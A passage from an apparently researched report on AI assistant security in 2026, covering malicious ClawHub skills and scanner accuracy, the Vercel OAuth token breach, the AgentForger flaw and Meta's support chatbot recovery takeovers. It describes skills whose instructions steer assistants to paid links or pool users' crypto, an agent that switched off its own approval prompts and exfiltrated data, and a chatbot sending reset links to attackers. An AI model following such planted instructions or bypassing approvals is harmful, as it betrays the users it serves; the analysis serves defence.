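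Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had failed to block between February and May 2026, although the store was scanning everything by then. Three of the skills delivered conventional malware, and one of those had escaped detection because its file was too large for many scanners to process. Palo Alto now sells Koi's software, so these findings are not fully independent of Koi's.

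The other two skills did harm through their instructions. One offered advice on banks and brokers to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It had the assistant fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and always use the links in the list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list, and therefore the advice, at any time. The second had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet, as part of a scheme to push up the price of a new coin. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts.

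An honest shopping skill might also tell an assistant to use a particular list of links. To recognise a dishonest one, a reviewer has to know who profits and whether the user has been told, and a file's fingerprint doesn't contain that information.

A skill can also affect sessions that don't use it. One skill in Guo and colleagues' collection changed the assistant's start-up settings so that every later session ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

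Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. They had generated most of the malicious ones themselves and confirmed in a sandbox that the attacks worked. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills, but about 88% of the 703 real ones from ClawHub, most of which led to ordinary malware. Virus scanning was therefore a good defence against what criminals had already published, but it would work poorly if they put their attacks in instructions instead of code.

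The most sensitive scanner, made by the software company Sentry, uses a language model to read the code and instructions together. It caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless ones, or 23.4%. This is a serious problem when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a store has 10,000 skills and 30 of them are malicious:

malicious skills caught = 30 × 0.984 ≈ 30

false alarms = 9,970 × 0.234 ≈ 2,330

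Only about one warning in 80 would concern a malicious skill. The store would have to pay people to investigate the other 79, or its users would learn to ignore the warnings.

### How ClawHub vets skills now

OpenClaw responded to the February findings by sending every skill to VirusTotal, whose checks include analysis by a language model. ClawHub automatically approved skills that the model classified as harmless, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. It rescanned the skills daily. OpenClaw admitted at the time that a skill using ordinary language to misdirect an agent "won't trigger a virus signature".

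In June ClawHub added SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip maker NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions and for differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. An AI agent now gives a verdict based on the results of SkillSpector, VirusTotal and a check for dangerous code. Each skill has a card showing who published it, where it came from and what it can do. ClawHub verifies these details itself, so users don't have to rely on the publisher's description.

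The three scanners rarely agreed on which skills to flag. Of 67,453 skills, only 468 were flagged by all three, OpenClaw reports. The final verdict was "malicious" for 206 skills and "suspicious" for 25,504. SkillSpector had flagged almost half of the store but only 14 of the 206 malicious skills, while VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them. OpenClaw reasonably explains that the scanners look for different things. But a "suspicious" label on more than a third of the store gives someone like Maria little help in choosing a skill.

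Stores also differ widely in how often they use such labels. *Context Matters* (2026) found that the share of skills marked suspicious ranged from 6% in one store to 46.8% on ClawHub, and suggests that high figures may reflect false alarms. Security checks also miss malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 malicious skills that two researchers confirmed by hand, 262 of them from three stores that already had such checks. That study dates from March, so it doesn't show how well ClawHub's newer system works.

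### Signing, review, permission lists and sandboxes

Common protections against bad downloads include store review, signing and permission lists. A publisher signs a download by attaching a cryptographic mark that anyone can check. A permission list states what a skill may use, such as email or the internet.

| Protection | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | A package that someone has altered, or that doesn't come from the named publisher | A dishonest publisher; a publisher whose signing key an attacker has stolen |
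| Store review | Known malware; instructions that plainly don't fit the skill's stated purpose | Harm that resembles the skill's normal work; material that the skill fetches later |
| Permission list | A request for access that the task doesn't need | Misuse of access that the task does need |
| Sandbox | Attempts to reach forbidden files or websites, if it records what it blocks | Bad advice; misuse of permitted services; flaws in the sandbox itself |

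Signing would not have stopped the skill that compared contracts, because the attacker published it. Signing can still help a store link many skills to the same person, which matters when two accounts produce most of the malware. But banning a publisher achieves little if they can return with a new account a week later.

Review is particularly weak against skills that fetch instructions or code from the web while they run. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found such fetching in 2.9% of ClawHub's skills and in 21% of those they had confirmed as malicious. A publisher can wait for approval and then change what the skill fetches from their website. Daily scans may miss the change because the package in the store stays the same. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to put everything a skill needs inside the package.

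A permission list could have helped the user in the Cowork case. A tool for comparing two documents doesn't need to read email or contact outside servers, so a request for either permission would have been a warning. The software also has to enforce the list. Liu and colleagues report that installing a skill usually gives it all of the user's privileges, with little or no further confirmation. A permission list also wouldn't have caught the skill with the paid links, because a skill that gives financial advice has a good reason to look things up online.

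A sandbox can limit the damage even when nobody has recognised that a skill is malicious. ChatMate and the Cowork attack show that sandboxes can fail, but an attack is much harder when it requires finding a flaw in the sandbox than when the skill can already use everything on the computer. For Maria's contract, the sandbox could allow access only to the two documents. A malicious skill could still give her a false comparison, but it couldn't read her mail or send the contract to anyone.

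## Whose authority does an assistant use when it signs in?

Before Maria's assistant can compare the two contracts, it has to fetch them from her company's file store using her access. Each request includes a token, and the file store checks what the token permits before sending the file. It would send the same file to anyone else who presented that token.

Most of the attacks described so far depended on a model reading an outsider's text. Someone who steals a token can skip that step and use the employee's access directly. In spring 2026 an attacker did this to Vercel, which hosts other companies' websites.

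### From the consent screen to the token

Many connectors get their access tokens through a standard called OAuth. If Maria connects an assistant to her Google account, the process works like this:

1. The assistant's software sends her browser to Google with a list of the permissions it wants. OAuth calls these scopes. One scope might cover reading files and another sending mail.
2. Google has Maria sign in, with a second factor such as a code from her phone if her company requires one. It then shows her a consent screen, which names the app and the permissions.
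3. If she agrees, Google sends her browser back to the assistant's software with a code that works once and expires quickly. The software exchanges the code for tokens.
4. The software attaches an access token to every request it makes. This token typically works for about an hour. The software also keeps a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens without involving Maria.
5. The arrangement ends when Maria or her company's administrator removes the app's access, or when Google cancels it. The refresh token then stops working.

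Agarwal, writing for the security company Averlon, explains that the app stores these tokens on its own servers so that it can contact Google on the user's behalf. An assistant that works while Maria's laptop is off needs some arrangement like this, but the security of her Google account now also depends on that of the app maker's servers.

The permissions Maria grants on the consent screen largely determine what a thief could do with her tokens. Even for a small job, an app may request access to all her files, mail and calendar so that it can help with other jobs later. If the screen only lets her agree or cancel, she must grant everything the app requests or go without it.

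An employer can also restrict which apps its staff connect. According to OpenAI, only a workspace's owners or administrators can add a custom app in the business versions of ChatGPT, and each employee must then link their own account before using it. Linking gives the app the employee's access, and the app can then use a valid token many times without showing the consent screen again.

### Why a second factor doesn't stop a stolen token

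Google checks Maria's password and phone code before it issues the token. The token shows that she passed, so Google doesn't repeat the checks when a request includes it. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them.

A stolen access token may be useless within an hour, but a thief who can use a stolen refresh token can keep getting new access tokens until someone revokes the refresh token. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) points out that these tokens also keep working after a password change. Some services cancel certain tokens when the password changes, but an employee who suspects a break-in shouldn't rely on that and also needs to remove the app's access.

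The thief's requests can be hard to recognise because they use the permissions of an app that the employee approved. An investigator can look for unusual times, locations or amounts of data, if the records still exist. Trend Micro says many Google Workspace subscriptions keep OAuth logs for six months by default.

Some services can tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that the token is useless without the key. This helps if a thief has only the token, but less if the thief has broken into the app's servers and can use the key there.

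The same weakness had already caused a larger breach. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Drift, a chat product owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, and used them to enter its customers' systems. Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of the security vendor Polygraf AI, told SecurityBrief UK that the attackers reached hundreds of customer environments, though this is a round figure that has not been verified.

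### One employee's grant at Vercel

In June 2025 the AI company Context.ai released an office suite with AI agents that helped users make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. An optional feature let the agents act in the user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All" when the suite requested permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel itself was not a customer of Context.ai.

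The attacker reached Vercel's customers in several steps, which different organisations have described:

| When (2026) | What the attacker used | What it opened | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Logins that malware had taken from a Context.ai employee's computer | Probably Context.ai's systems | The security company Hudson Rock |
| March | Access to Context.ai's servers | Users' OAuth tokens | Context.ai |
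| March | The Vercel employee's token | The employee's Google Workspace account | Context.ai and Vercel |
| March to April | The Google account | The employee's Vercel account, then internal systems | Vercel |
| March to April | The internal systems | Customers' stored secrets | Vercel |

The malware is the least certain part. Hudson Rock found that Lumma, a program that steals saved logins, had infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who was downloading cheats for the game Roblox. The stolen data included logins for Google Workspace and several of the company's developer tools. Trend Micro treats this infection as the confirmed start of the attack. But Context.ai's statement of 19 April doesn't mention malware, and Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* reported two days later that the company had yet to explain how the attacker first got in. Hudson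 Rock's explanation fits the dates and the stolen logins, so it is probably right.

Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the office suite and its servers. But it realised only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken users' tokens too. Shutting down a server doesn't cancel Google-issued tokens that an attacker has already copied. For at least two and a half weeks, Context.ai didn't warn those users that they needed to revoke their tokens.

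Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to other services, notes that Context.ai has not disclosed whether it encrypted the tokens. Since the attacker could use at least one, either Context.ai had left it unencrypted or the attacker could also get the key.

Vercel has not explained exactly how the attacker got from the employee's Google account into its systems. The attacker might have used the account to sign in to other services, which many companies allow, or found a password or login link in the employee's mailbox, since mailboxes often contain them. Vercel (2026) says the attacker then found and decrypted some of its customers' environment variables, the settings a website needs to run. These often include database passwords and keys for payment services.

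Customers could mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading it back later. The attacker got variables that customers had not marked, and Trend Micro says that new variables were unmarked by default. Trend Micro also describes the unmarked variables as unencrypted, but Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said that Vercel encrypted all stored customer variables. His statement fits the company's report that the attacker decrypted them. Such encryption protects data on a stolen disk but does little against someone using an account that can decrypt the data.

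Customers therefore lost secrets, though Vercel has not published how many were affected. It first reported a "limited subset" and later found a few more accounts. It also found some compromised customer accounts that it believes were unrelated to this attack. Vercel, working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, confirmed that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes. It declared the incident closed on 16 October.

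One customer said that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked key that he had stored only at Vercel. If he is right, the key had already leaked nine days before Vercel announced the breach. Trend Micro rightly cautions that this is a single report and doesn't show that Vercel knew earlier. A person claiming to belong to the criminal group ShinyHunters offered Vercel data for sale, but known members of the group denied involvement, and nobody has verified the seller's claims.

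The attacker stole the tokens from Context.ai's servers and had no need to deceive its agents with planted instructions. Neither company's account mentions such deception. The same theft would have worked against a calendar app with the same permissions. AI mattered mainly because the maker of an assistant that offers to do many kinds of office work has a reason to request access to nearly everything, and then holds that access for all its users. Vercel warned that the compromise could affect the app's hundreds of users across many organisations.

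Rauch also strongly suspects that the attackers used AI to work faster, citing their speed and their knowledge of Vercel's systems. Skilled people with ordinary scripts can work quickly too, so this is at most a plausible guess.

The two companies emphasise different mistakes. Vercel traces the incident to the break-in at Context.ai. Context.ai adds that Vercel's own settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to a company account. Both points seem fair, though each favours the company making it. A rule at Vercel against unapproved apps could have prevented the grant. Revoking every user's token in March might have stopped the attack before it reached Vercel, although the attacker may have used the token by then.

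### An agent the employee never meant to create

At Vercel, the attacker had to steal a token. In July 2026 the security company Zenity described AgentForger, a flaw that let an outsider use an employee's connectors without stealing a token, by having ChatGPT build a new agent in the employee's account.

The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes an attack that required the victim only to click a link to the real ChatGPT site. The link carried the attacker's instructions for building an agent, and ChatGPT's agent builder ran them without waiting for the user to confirm. The victim had to be signed in to ChatGPT, with access to workspace agents and at least one connected service, such as Outlook or Slack.

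In Zenity's demonstration, the builder connected the new agent to services that the victim had already authorised for other purposes, so no new OAuth consent screen appeared. The builder then turned off the agent's approval prompts, published the agent and started it. The builder also ran the agent in a preview, which used the victim's real accounts.

The agent then checked the victim's inbox every five minutes for emails from the attacker, carried out the orders in them and sent back the results. It kept doing this after the victim closed ChatGPT. On the researchers' orders, it mapped the organisation, with names, roles and current projects. It also found a board presentation, an export of staff pay and a database password that someone had posted in Slack. It sent colleagues a message under the victim's name with a link to a fake login page.

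Zenity compares the flaw to cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a user's browser sends a website a request that an attacker wrote. The site accepts the request because the user is already signed in on that browser, although the user never meant to send it. A traditional forged request might change one setting or make one purchase, but AgentForger's request created an agent that could keep taking instructions.

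In SearchLeak, a similar link made Copilot run one search. AgentForger was more serious because the same request could change the approval settings. Approval prompts can't restrain an agent if its instructions can switch them off. Changing those settings should require a separate confirmation from the user, outside the conversation with the builder.

Zenity reported AgentForger on 4 June 2026. OpenAI confirmed it the next day and fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, praised the speed of the response. Zenity demonstrated the attack on its own test victim, and The Decoder mentions no attack on a real one. The Decoder also doesn't say whether OpenAI searched for agents that might have been created this way before the fix. That search would matter because the fix wouldn't by itself delete such agents.

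A victim who did find a strange agent would have to delete it or disconnect the services it used. Changing the ChatGPT password might not stop the agent, because it didn't depend on the attacker being able to sign in. As in the Azure DevOps case, the logs of the connected services could also mislead an investigator, because the agent acted as the victim.

### What remains open after a dot signs in

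Some websites have no connector. Maria's timber supplier, for instance, might have a customer site where she checks deliveries and downloads invoices. An assistant can use such a site only by signing in through a browser, as a person would.

OpenAI's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, has accepted sign-ins for some ChatGPT tasks since 25 August 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. OpenAI's documentation had ruled them out shortly before. Dots followed on 2 December and can use a login from OpenAI's password manager, the one on the user's phone or 1Password (Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026)).

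When a dot reaches the supplier's login page, Maria gets a permission request. With 1Password, she chooses the saved login, checks the website's address and approves. OpenAI says that the model doesn't see the password. She can also type the password into a secure form, which passes it directly to the remote browser. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a second model checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing before the form appears. These protections don't cover a password that she pastes into the chat.

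1Password has published more detail about its similar product for Anthropic's Claude. When Claude requests a login, 1Password shows it only the title, username and website. 1Password then fills in the password itself, but only on a page that matches the website saved with the login. Claude stops reading the page while this happens, and if the sign-in fails, 1Password clears the password before Claude continues. The version for dots may work differently.

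After a successful sign-in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session. The browser sends it with every later request, so Maria doesn't have to enter her password on each page. The cookie therefore works much like an access token. Notebookcheck points out that the cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor. OpenAI says that the sign-in lasts for future tasks until it expires. The website generally sets that time limit, which might be a few minutes at a bank and several weeks at a shop.

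| What an attacker tries | Does hiding the password help? |
|---|---|
| Make the model reveal the password | Yes, because the model never receives it |
| Bring the assistant to a fake login page | Yes, if the password manager checks the address before filling in the password |
| Find the password in old conversations | Yes, unless the user pasted it there |
| Plant instructions that misuse the account after sign-in | No, because the assistant is already inside |
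| Copy the session cookie from the remote browser | No, because the cookie works without the password |
| Take over the user's ChatGPT account and give the dot orders | No, because the dot may still be signed in elsewhere |

Hiding the password is worthwhile because a stolen password can work for years and people reuse passwords on other sites. But it doesn't control what the agent does inside a signed-in session. 1Password lists that behaviour among the risks it accepts and leaves it to the agent's maker.

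Suppose Maria approves her assistant's sign-in to a supplier's website on Monday so that it can download one invoice. On Thursday the assistant returns to check a delivery, reads a message that someone has written on the site with instructions for it, and follows them. Maria's approval on Monday still lets the assistant in, although she gave it for a different job and had no chance to see the message.

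OpenAI limits what the dot could do next. It says the user must take over the browser for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password. The dot should also ask before making a payment or a booking. By default it asks before opening a website that is new to it, though in this example Maria has already allowed the site. These limits would make it harder to steal her money, but they do less to stop the dot from reading her order history and the prices she pays. OpenAI acknowledges that its defences against planted instructions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

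When it launched its platform for personal agents in October, 1Password (2026) said an agent should be able to do its job without permanent access to everything behind an account. A browser session is usually temporary, but it tends to give access to everything behind the account because few websites let people sign in with only some of their permissions. OAuth allows narrower access because an app can request a single scope. OpenAI advises people to use a connected app instead of the cloud browser when both can do the job.

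Time limits can also be misleading. In the product for Claude, 1Password deletes its temporary copy of a login when the task ends, and after nine hours at the latest, but the website's session can last longer.

Maria can sign a dot out of a website by clearing that site's cookies in ChatGPT's settings. Many websites also have a button that ends every session on the account. Either method stops the dot from reading anything more, but doesn't remove what it has already learned. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that users can't currently view or delete individual memories that a dot has saved.

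Maria's ChatGPT account needs better protection than it did when it held only conversations, because whoever controls it may be able to use every site where her dot is signed in. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes optional protections, including shorter ChatGPT sign-in sessions in case someone compromises one. The same reasoning applies to a dot's sessions on other websites.

### Giving the assistant its own identity

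Maria could ask her company to give the assistant its own account, as it would for a temporary worker, so the assistant doesn't have to sign in as her. The company might give this account access to the purchasing folder and a shared mailbox for suppliers, but not to Maria's personal mail.

| | The assistant borrows Maria's identity | The assistant has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | What Maria can open, within the scopes she granted | What the company has given the assistant |
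| Audit trail | Actions may appear under Maria's name | Actions appear under the assistant's name, but the log may not show who requested them |
| Revocation | Maria or an administrator removes each app's access and ends each session | An administrator disables one account, which stops the assistant for everyone who uses it |
| If Maria changes jobs | The assistant's access changes with hers | The assistant keeps its access until someone changes it |

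A separate identity might have limited the damage at Vercel. If the employee had shared a few documents with an account belonging to the Context.ai agent, a stolen token for that account would have opened those documents but not the employee's Google account, which gave access to Vercel's internal systems. This only helps if the company keeps the agent's permissions narrow, because an agent with its own account and access to everything would be at least as dangerous as one that uses Maria's account.

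A shared assistant can also become a confused deputy for people inside the company. Suppose the purchasing assistant can read the notes on maximum prices, and a trainee who isn't allowed to open them asks it for a summary. If the software checks only the assistant's permissions, the trainee gets the prices. The software should check both sets of permissions and allow only what they have in common:

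access = (what the person can open) ∩ (what the assistant can open)

Maria can open the purchasing records, the price notes and her own salary file. The assistant can open the purchasing records, the price notes and the customer complaints. When it works for Maria, it should be able to reach only the files both of them can open, which are the purchasing records and the price notes. When it works for the trainee, it should be able to reach only the purchasing records. A planted instruction could still make it leak the price notes during a job for Maria, but not her salary file.

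For this to work, each request has to identify both the person and the assistant. Token Exchange, a 2020 extension to OAuth, already allows this. It separates delegation, in which the token names both the user and the program acting for them, from impersonation, in which the program can't be told apart from the user. With delegation, a log could record that the purchasing assistant opened the price notes for Maria. But the file store has to support such tokens, and the system's designers have to use them.

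Some products partly address this problem. 1Password offers companies tools that issue tokens to particular agents, create login details when a task starts and delete them when it ends. In its product for Claude, each session has its own identity, and 1Password records every login it releases. But the website still records an ordinary sign-in by Maria. To find out whether she or Claude changed an order, an investigator would have to compare the times in 1Password's history with those in the website's log.

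OpenAI has announced specialist dots for organisations and is bringing them to Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing a company's AI agents (OpenAI's *Introducing dots*). A central list of agents would help a company notice forgotten ones and switch them off, but it would not by itself limit what each agent can access.

In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper invited comments on how organisations should identify agents, control their access and trace their actions back to a person, and on whether existing standards such as OAuth could meet these needs. It proposed a project and didn't impose any requirements.

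Companies also have to control who can create an agent. AgentForger's agent had its own name and settings page, but the victim never knowingly created it. A company that automatically gave every new agent its own account would have given one to the attacker's agent too. Requiring an administrator to approve each new agent would have inconvenienced staff, but the administrator could have asked the employee what this agent was for.

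## Can an assistant safely decide who owns an account?

Almost every online account has a second way in, for owners who have forgotten their password or lost their phone. Suppose Maria's company shows its furniture on Instagram and registered the account with its sales email address. If someone clicks "Forgot password", Instagram emails a reset link to that address. Whoever opens the link can choose a new password and, unless the account has another security check, take it over.

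A thief who can read the sales mailbox can therefore also get into the Instagram account. SearchLeak could have exposed emailed login codes in a similar way. If the thief can change the account's recovery address, they don't need the mailbox, because the next recovery link will be sent to the address they chose.

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by getting an AI support assistant to send account recovery links to the attackers' own addresses. Meta, which owns Instagram, had built the assistant to help people who were locked out of their accounts.

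### What a confirmation code proves

Websites often check a new email address by sending a code to it. Typing in the code proves that a person can read mail at that address, which catches spelling mistakes and stops people from registering an address that belongs to someone else. It doesn't show who owns the account.

To change the address on an account safely, a website needs evidence of two things:

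- **Control of the new address:** the person can read a code sent there.
- **Ownership of the account:** the person can do something that only the owner should be able to do, such as read a code sent to the old address or approve the change on a phone already linked to the account.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video, published by pro-Iran hackers, in which an attacker started a password reset for an Instagram account, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used the code to reset the password. The code worked as it should, but it confirmed only that the attacker could read mail sent to the new address.

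### Six weeks of takeovers

News reports disagree about when Meta launched the assistant. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* gives December 2025, while Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* gives March 2026. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) includes both dates, announcing a test on Facebook in December and, in a later update, the wide release on both services in March. By then Meta had also begun offering the assistant to some people in the US and Canada who couldn't log in. This step mattered most for security because, unlike logged-in users, these people hadn't already given any proof of identity.

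In early June, Meta told US state authorities about the attack. The table combines information from Meta's letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026); its entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026); and the first news report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

| Date | What happened | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | Meta began testing the assistant on Facebook | Meta |
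| 19 March 2026 | Meta released it widely on Facebook and Instagram | Meta |
| 17 April | The breach began | Maine Attorney General |
| 31 May | Instructions spread on Telegram, a messaging service | Krebs on Security |
| 31 May | Meta discovered the attack and disabled the recovery tool | Meta |
| 1 June | The first news report appeared, and Meta said it had fixed the problem | 404 Media, Krebs on Security |
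| 5 June | Meta wrote to state attorneys general | Meta |

The attack may have started earlier. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* cites a security blog, The CyberSec Guru, which traced the first mention of it on Telegram to late March. The Decoder also reports that Meta disabled the flawed functions on the evening of 29 May. Meta's own date of 31 May, given in a letter to an attorney general, is more credible because the company had no reason to make its response look slower.

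The stolen accounts included those of the Obama White House (dormant since 2017), the cosmetics chain Sephora and the home-security company SimpliSafe. Some attackers posted pro-Iran messages from the account of John Bentivegna, the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Others wanted short usernames, which sell for large sums. Two of the stolen names were reportedly worth more than $1 million together.

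Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, told Reuters that reinstating her account took about 5 to 10 minutes. Other victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. Attackers also changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts, which is harder to undo than a changed password. Europa Press' *La brecha de seguridad en la IA de soporte de Meta* (2026) explains that anyone can register the old name as soon as it becomes free, and that Meta then can't simply give it back.

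### Counting the victims

Meta reported to Maine that 20,225 people were affected. It counted users who didn't have two-factor authentication, whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. SecurityWeek reports that the true number could be smaller, because some of these users may have reset their own passwords with the tool, as Meta intended.

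A few days later, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reported, citing Meta's internal documents, that the attack affected about 34,000 accounts. It said the attackers breached 20,000 of them, which matches the official count. Europa Press presents the larger figure as a rise from 20,000 victims to 34,000, but the two figures measure different things. Perhaps a second factor stopped the attackers at many of the other 14,000 accounts, but Meta hasn't said so.

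Reports also disagree about whether two-factor authentication protected people. The Decoder says the attackers bypassed it entirely, and MacRumors says they seem to have done so in some cases. Meta says attackers who reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Meta's count of victims can't confirm this, because it leaves out everyone who had turned it on. But the hackers who published the video also said their method failed on protected accounts, and they had good reason to say so if it had worked.

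Two-factor authentication therefore very probably stopped this method, but attackers may still have taken over some accounts in another way. The Decoder reports that when Instagram asked for a video selfie, attackers faked one from the victim's public photos, though it doesn't say whether this got them past a second factor.

It is less clear when the takeovers ended. Pixel Envy's *The Meta A.I.-Powered Instagram Account Takeover Problem Gets Worse* quotes a TechCrunch report that the campaign appeared to continue after Meta called the problem resolved. Meta says that on 31 May it also cancelled every reset link the flawed software had issued. Some of the later activity may have come from accounts that attackers already controlled.

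### Was the model persuaded, or was a check missing?

Several experts told Reuters that the attackers had persuaded the chatbot, and described this kind of attack as prompt injection. Willison (2026) thought it hardly qualified. The attackers were users who asked the chatbot for what they wanted, without planting anything in an email or a web page. The assistant was still a confused deputy, because it could have a reset link sent to any address and the attackers could not.

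Meta blames the software around the model. It says in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug in separate code let the system send a link without checking the address against the one on file.

The two explanations would leave different traces and need different repairs:

| | The attackers persuaded the model | The software lacked an ownership check |
|---|---|---|
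| What an attacker needs | A convincing story | A plain request |
| Would the same request work in a web form? | No, because a form can't be persuaded | Yes, if the form used the same code |
| Repair | Train the model to be more suspicious, and limit attempts | Make the software refuse unknown addresses |
| How to test the repair | Many varied conversations | A short list of requests with wrong addresses |

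The evidence favours the missing check as the explanation. The request in the video was short and polite, and it gave the assistant no evidence of ownership. The attackers put their real effort into fooling other automated checks. They used a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the victim's home, and some of them made the fake selfies. If the model had been the main obstacle, they would have needed a more convincing request.

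Meta has an obvious interest in defending its AI, and no outsider has published an examination of the code. Its explanation also leaves out a design decision. Compare two commands that a company could give its assistant:

send_reset(account, address)

send_reset(account)

With the first command, the address comes from the conversation, so the software must check it. With the second, the software looks up the address itself, so a stranger can't supply a different one. Meta's letter describes a system of the first kind. Even if the missing comparison was an ordinary programming mistake, Meta chose to let someone who hadn't logged in suggest where the link should go. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift fairly described that choice when he told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

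A more suspicious model would have stopped some of the attackers, but they could try again. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the model, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. (The numbers are invented.) Limiting attempts per account would help, but an attacker who would accept any valuable username can move on to another account.

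Persuasion may matter in other cases. The Decoder, again citing The CyberSec Guru, describes a second method, still unpatched at the time, in which attackers gave Meta's assistant supposed evidence that someone had hacked the account. That report is unconfirmed. An ownership check in the software would also stop this method, since the outcome wouldn't depend on the assistant's judgment.

### The same trick by telephone

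People in customer support fall for such requests too, as the threat researcher Ian Goldin pointed out to Krebs on Security. In August 2012, the journalist Mat Honan described in Wired how hackers broke into his accounts because they wanted his three-letter Twitter name. They phoned Amazon, whose staff added a new email address to his account, which let them reset the password and see the last four digits of his credit card. Apple's support staff then accepted those digits and his billing address as proof of identity, although the caller couldn't answer his security questions. The hackers used his Apple account to get into his Google and Twitter accounts and erase his phone, tablet and laptop.

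Amazon's staff made almost the same mistake 14 years before Meta's software did, and the attackers were after the same kind of prize. Comparing the two cases helps show what automation changed.

For a single victim, the difference in speed between the Apple and Instagram takeovers hardly matters. By Honan's account, 17 minutes passed between the call to Apple and the password reset. Meta (2026) says that its assistant typically answers in under five seconds, but an Instagram takeover still took minutes.

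Scale changed far more. Each of the calls in 2012 occupied a hacker and an employee, while Meta's assistant could talk to many people at once, day and night. Between 17 April and 31 May, Meta's official count works out at an average of

20,225 ÷ 44 days ≈ 460 accounts a day,

though the true pace was probably uneven, since the instructions spread widely only at the end.

Automation also made the mistake more consistent. Apple said its staff had not completely followed its policies, so another employee might have refused. But the method also worked when Wired's journalists tried it on a different account, so Apple's staff were fairly predictable too. With Meta's software, an attacker didn't need to find a careless employee. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) similarly compares one support worker who wrongly approves a request with a system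 that repeats the error around the clock.

Consistency also makes a flaw faster to fix. Once Meta knew about this one, it could remove it everywhere in a day, whereas a company with thousands of support staff would have to retrain them all. But Meta took more than six weeks to notice the flaw. In March it had described an AI system that recognised a takeover from a login at a new location followed by a new password and changes to the profile. An attacker who seemed to be in the victim's home town would have hidden the first of those signs.

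After Honan's article, Amazon stopped letting callers change the email addresses on their accounts by phone, Wired reported. It took the decision away from its staff rather than relying on them to get better at judging callers.

### The assistant takes the request, and fixed code checks it

An AI assistant can work under the same rule. It may collect a request, but ordinary software with fixed rules should verify who owns the account. If someone asks for help with the furniture maker's Instagram account, recovery could work like this:

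1. The assistant finds out what is wrong, identifies the account and submits a recovery request. It can't mark a check as passed or choose a different one.
2. The software looks up the addresses and devices already on file and asks for confirmation there.
3. If the owner confirms, the software sends the reset link. If nobody does, it refuses, and the assistant explains what to do next.

The assistant can be as friendly and eager to help as Meta likes, because nothing a stranger says to it counts as proof. The Decoder recommends much the same check, through the original email address or a device the owner has already verified. Meta says it will compare addresses before it relaunches the tool and that it is reviewing similar recovery systems. According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, Meta paused one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password, and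 left its other AI support products running.

Fixed code can contain mistakes too, as Meta's did, but a programmer can test it with an address that doesn't belong to the account and expect it to refuse every time.

A strict check also locks out some real owners. Maria would fail it if the furniture maker had closed its old sales mailbox and she had lost the only phone on file. Meta's users had struggled to get back into their accounts long before the assistant. According to NAAG, the national association of attorneys general, 41 attorneys general had written to the company earlier, asking it to protect accounts better after a sharp rise in takeovers and complaints from users who couldn't get help.

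Meta defends its automated support by saying that recoveries of hacked accounts in the US and Canada rose by 30% last year. But it had already published a similar figure on 4 December 2025, the day it announced the assistant's first test, so the assistant can't explain much of the increase. Meta credited clearer recovery steps and better recognition of people's usual devices, neither of which requires a chatbot to decide who owns an account.

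Owners like Maria need a slower way to recover their accounts. The software could send a warning to every old address and device, wait several days for an objection, and then have a trained person examine company documents. It could also block username changes for a few weeks after any recovery. The delay would annoy Maria, but a thief couldn't sell the username until the block ended, and the real owner would have time to object.

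## What have these failures cost, and who has paid?

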